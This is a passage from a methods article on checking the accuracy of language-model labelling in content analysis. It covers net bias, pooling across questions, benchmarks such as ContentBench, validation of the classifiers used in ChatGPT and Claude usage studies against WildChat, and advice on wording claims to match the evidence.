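| **Questions that differ a lot ($\tau$ = 8.5)** | 78% | 9.9 ± 7.8 |
| **Questions that differ little ($\tau$ = 2)** | 16% | 4.1 ± 3.6 |

These margins treat the average and $\tau$ as known. With six earlier questions they are only rough estimates, so the true margins are wider.

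Pooling adds almost nothing with questions as varied as the six above. It helps when the questions are closely related, such as whether an article reports a protest about wages, housing or the climate, and share the same model, archive, answer format and definition of a protest. If six such questions had biases of 8, 6, 9, 5, 8 and 6 points, the prediction interval for a seventh would run from about 3 to 11 points, and the researchers could reasonably expect the model to over-assign the label there too. They have to choose the group before seeing the biases, because picking six questions with similar results would produce a narrow interval however much the bias varied across other questions.

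One question can be an exception among others that look alike. With the better prompt, GPT-5.2 still produced a large surplus of "hostile" labels on Hakimi and colleagues' TikTok comments, but only for border control. The question, prompt and platform were the same for every topic. Pooling the topics with a small $\tau$ would have treated most of the border-control result as noise. When a local sample contradicts the group, that is a reason to collect more labels before shrinking any estimates.

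### Twenty-seven questions for GPT-4

Pangakis and Wolken tested GPT-4 on 27 yes-or-no questions, which gives an idea of how much real questions differ. They took the questions from 11 datasets that were password-protected or came directly from researchers, so the labels were unlikely to be in GPT-4's training data. For each question, they revised the prompt using 250 labelled texts and then measured the results on up to 1,000 others.

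F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. Even with the same model and the same collection of American political speeches, F1 was 0.81 on one question and 0.26 on another. Some of this gap may be due to one label being rarer than the other, since F1 tends to be lower for rare labels even when the error rates don't change.

Recall exceeded precision on 20 of the 27 questions, which means that GPT-4 over-assigned those labels in the samples. Over-assignment is therefore the better guess for a new question of this kind, but that guess would be wrong about a quarter of the time, and the count doesn't show how large the bias would be.

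Pangakis and Wolken also repeated 14 of the questions seven months later, in November 2023. Average accuracy rose by less than one percentage point and F1 by 0.022, so the hosted GPT-4 model performed much the same. Revising the prompts usually helped only a little. They found GPT-4 better at tasks close to summarising than at tasks that needed cultural knowledge or an understanding of the conversation, but they hesitated to make this a rule for which questions are safe.

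### ContentBench and other shared benchmarks

If every question needs its own check, a shared test might save researchers work. Haman built ContentBench for a related purpose, to track over time how well inexpensive models do content analysis. Its first dataset is the 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research, and datasets on politics, the news media and education are to follow. The prompt is fixed and each dataset has a version number, so results from different years are comparable.

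Such a benchmark is useful for ruling out models. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that runs on an ordinary computer, matched the reference on only 4% of the posts with difficult sarcasm. It is unsuitable for studying sarcastic comments unless there is strong evidence that it does better on those comments.

A high score is less informative because Haman kept only clear cases, and net bias often comes from borderline ones. The model that labelled all 20 borderline texts as protests would get a perfect score on a benchmark made from the 80 clear texts, despite its bias of 10 points.

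Public benchmarks also become less reliable over time, because later models may learn the posts and their labels in training once both are online. Pangakis and Wolken tried to avoid this problem. Benchmarks also mainly compare models, but in Baumann and colleagues' replication of 37 tasks, the task explained about eight times as much of the risk of a wrong conclusion as the model did. Most of the existing evidence covers only English, the sole language of the texts in about three quarters of the papers that Baumann and colleagues reviewed.

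Haman treats whether models can replace coders as a question for the whole suite, not for one dataset. If a suite with many human-labelled questions published both error rates for every label, researchers could estimate how much the rates vary between similar questions and use that spread in partial pooling. This would be more useful than ranking models, though researchers would still need some labels of their own.

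### Public conversations as a test for private ones

Sometimes researchers have the right question but can't read the texts. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied about 1.1 million messages from consumer users. (The 2026 study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan has the same main title.) To protect privacy, nobody on the team saw a message. A program removed personal details, and GPT-5 mini then labelled each message by topic, by work activity, by whether it related to paid work, and by whether the user was asking, doing or expressing something. GPT-5 judged whether the user seemed satisfied with the reply.

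The team checked these classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users had agreed to share them. A critical blog post, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports figures from the study's appendix. The check used 149 conversations, and the human annotators' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.46 on the topic and 0.13 on the user's satisfaction, which is barely better than chance.

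Even for WildChat, 149 conversations are too few to estimate net bias precisely. If a classifier and the reference disagreed on 10% of them, the interval would be about ±5 points, and the study reports several shares smaller than that. The satisfaction figure is the weakest, because people could hardly agree on which interactions were good and which were bad. The study reports that good ones outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues also compared this classifier with users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are a better standard because the users knew whether they were satisfied.

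The larger problem is that WildChat differs from ordinary use. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), who wrote the four-country study, applied the same set of topics to WildChat and to complete chat histories that they had paid people to donate:

| Share of conversations | WildChat | Donated histories |
|---|---|---|
| **Programming, India** | 34.4% | 7.6% |
| **Programming, Brazil** | 17.3% | 2.4% |
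| **Looking for specific information, India** | 7.0% | 19.6% |
| **Looking for specific information, Brazil** | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Language models assigned all these labels, and the donors were online gig workers, so the right-hand column doesn't accurately represent all users either. But the differences in programming are very large. The Allen Institute for AI, which released WildChat, attributes the dataset's technical slant to the website that hosted the chatbot, which mostly attracted developers and people in IT. It adds that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a service that requires an account.

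WildChat isn't uniformly technical, however. Willison's *What do people really ask chatbots?* cites a Washington Post analysis of 458 random queries, of which 7% were about coding and 21% were creative writing or role-play. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella put fiction writing at 40% of WildChat conversations in the United Kingdom.

The same error rates can make a classifier undercount a topic in one dataset and overcount it in another. Suppose the topic classifier labels 2% of other messages as programming and misses 10% of programming messages. It would undercount programming by 2.1 percentage points if programming makes up 34% of messages, but overcount it by 1.5 points, more than a third of the true figure, if programming makes up 4%. A team that corrected the private data for the undercount seen in WildChat would then raise an estimate that was already too high.

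How much this matters depends on the finding:

- Programming makes up a small share of messages. The study puts it at 4.2%. If the true share were 15%, the classifier would have to miss at least 72% of the programming messages, and more if it also made false positives. The finding is fairly safe, although the exact figure isn't.
- Non-work use is growing. Its measured share rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. With constant error rates, mistakes would only shrink such a rise. To produce all 20 points from nothing, at least one error rate would have to change by 20 points within a year.
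- About 11% of messages are "expressing". This is much less certain, since the definition covers whatever is neither a question nor a task, and a few points of bias would change the share substantially.

In the hand-labelled sample of donated conversations, another classifier used "expressing" more than twice as often as it should have. This error doesn't justify halving OpenAI's 11%, because that classifier worked from a different prompt and labelled whole conversations instead of single messages.

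Later work relies on the same check. OpenAI has reused the prompts for Signals, a data release with 100,000 messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025, which breaks topics down by age group and US state, among other things. OpenAI warns that figures based on fewer messages are more variable. But classification errors that differ between age groups or states would remain even in a huge sample, and the 149 public conversations used in the check are too few to detect them.

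Anthropic took a similar approach with about 4.5 million Claude conversations from April 2025. Its researchers used WildChat conversations to revise their definitions until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels. Agreement of 80% allows a net bias of up to 20 percentage points, and the figure probably overstates agreement if it comes from the same conversations used to revise the definitions.

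Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people who consented. A company could also ask a random sample of its users for permission to have people label a few of their messages. Those who agree will differ from those who refuse, but they will probably resemble the company's users as a whole more closely than WildChat's users do.

### The cost of checking every question

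Pangakis and Wolken conclude that researchers must validate every task separately. They expect this to remain true as models improve, because people will still write ambiguous prompts. Without human labels, they argue, researchers are assuming that the model applies the categories as intended.

Leading journals don't yet enforce this. Desai and colleagues describe validation in the papers they reviewed as inconsistent and limited. They distinguish studies that collected new human labels from those that reused published ones. This matters here because reused labels test a new study only if its definition and texts match the old ones.

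The usual objection to checking everything is the cost, and for some projects it is plainly valid. Chatterji and colleagues sorted messages into 332 work activities, so finding even 60 true examples of each would require nearly 20,000 labelled messages, and annotators would have to read many more to find the rare activities. Hansen considers validation without human benchmarks more objective, cheaper and easier to scale, but her method can miss a mismatch between the concept the model applies and the one the codebook defines.

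Using a stronger model as the judge saves a limited amount of work. Haman cites a 2024 theoretical result by Dorner and colleagues showing that if the judging model is no better than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the need for true labels by more than half.

The work involved in validation justifies checking some labels less thoroughly than others, but not skipping validation of a figure that matters. At a minute per text, one person can label 400 short texts in under seven hours. Labelling fifty takes less than an hour, and would have been enough to reveal GPT-5.2's surplus on border control. Labels that aren't used in any result don't need checking, and researchers can merge rare categories that they don't need to tell apart. A project with hundreds of labels can validate the few behind its main findings and publish the rest as uncorrected model output.

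Human labels can also be worth collecting as training data. Small classifiers that Pangakis and Wolken trained with 1,000 human labels did better than GPT-4 on 10 of 14 questions, though current models would be harder to beat.

### Wording a claim to fit the evidence

Researchers who can't afford more evidence can still make a narrower claim. These examples use invented figures, apart from the 11% in the ChatGPT study:

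| Evidence | Wording that fits | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| **400 random texts, one question** | "With this prompt, the model over-assigned 'protest' in this archive by 4.5 points (95% interval 1.4 to 7.6)" | "The model exaggerates protest" |
| **Six varied questions** | "Net bias ranged from −10 to +15 points" | "The model has a small upward bias of 2.5 points" |
| **A benchmark of clear cases** | "The model matched 98% of the labels on clear posts" | "The model codes as well as people" |
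| **Public texts, used to check labels on private ones** | "The classifier labelled 11% of messages 'expressing'; we checked it only on public conversations" | "In 11% of messages, users express themselves" |
| **No human labels** | "The model labelled 12% of articles 'protest'" | "12% of articles report a protest" |

A few rules produce wording of this kind:

1. Name the whole case: the model version, the prompt, the question, the collection and the date. "GPT-4 is biased" leaves out nearly everything a reader needs.
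2. Say who supplied the reference labels and how many texts they covered.
3. Give both error rates and the prevalence alongside the net bias, so that others can work out what the same rates would do to their own share.
4. State the direction only if the interval excludes zero, and claim an absence of bias only if the whole interval lies within a limit set beforehand.
5. With several questions, report the spread as well as the average, and use a prediction interval for any claim about the next one.
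6. Keep a claim about a total separate from a claim about a difference between groups, because evidence for one may not support the other.
7. When a result rests on a check made elsewhere, say which premises connect the two cases and which of them nobody has tested.

Calling a model "lenient" or "cautious" because of its bias on one question treats that result as a trait of the model. These words are fair only if the bias runs in the same direction on many different questions, including some where the label is common and some where it is rare. When the company updates the model, even a well-supported claim is supported only for the old version until someone labels a new sample.
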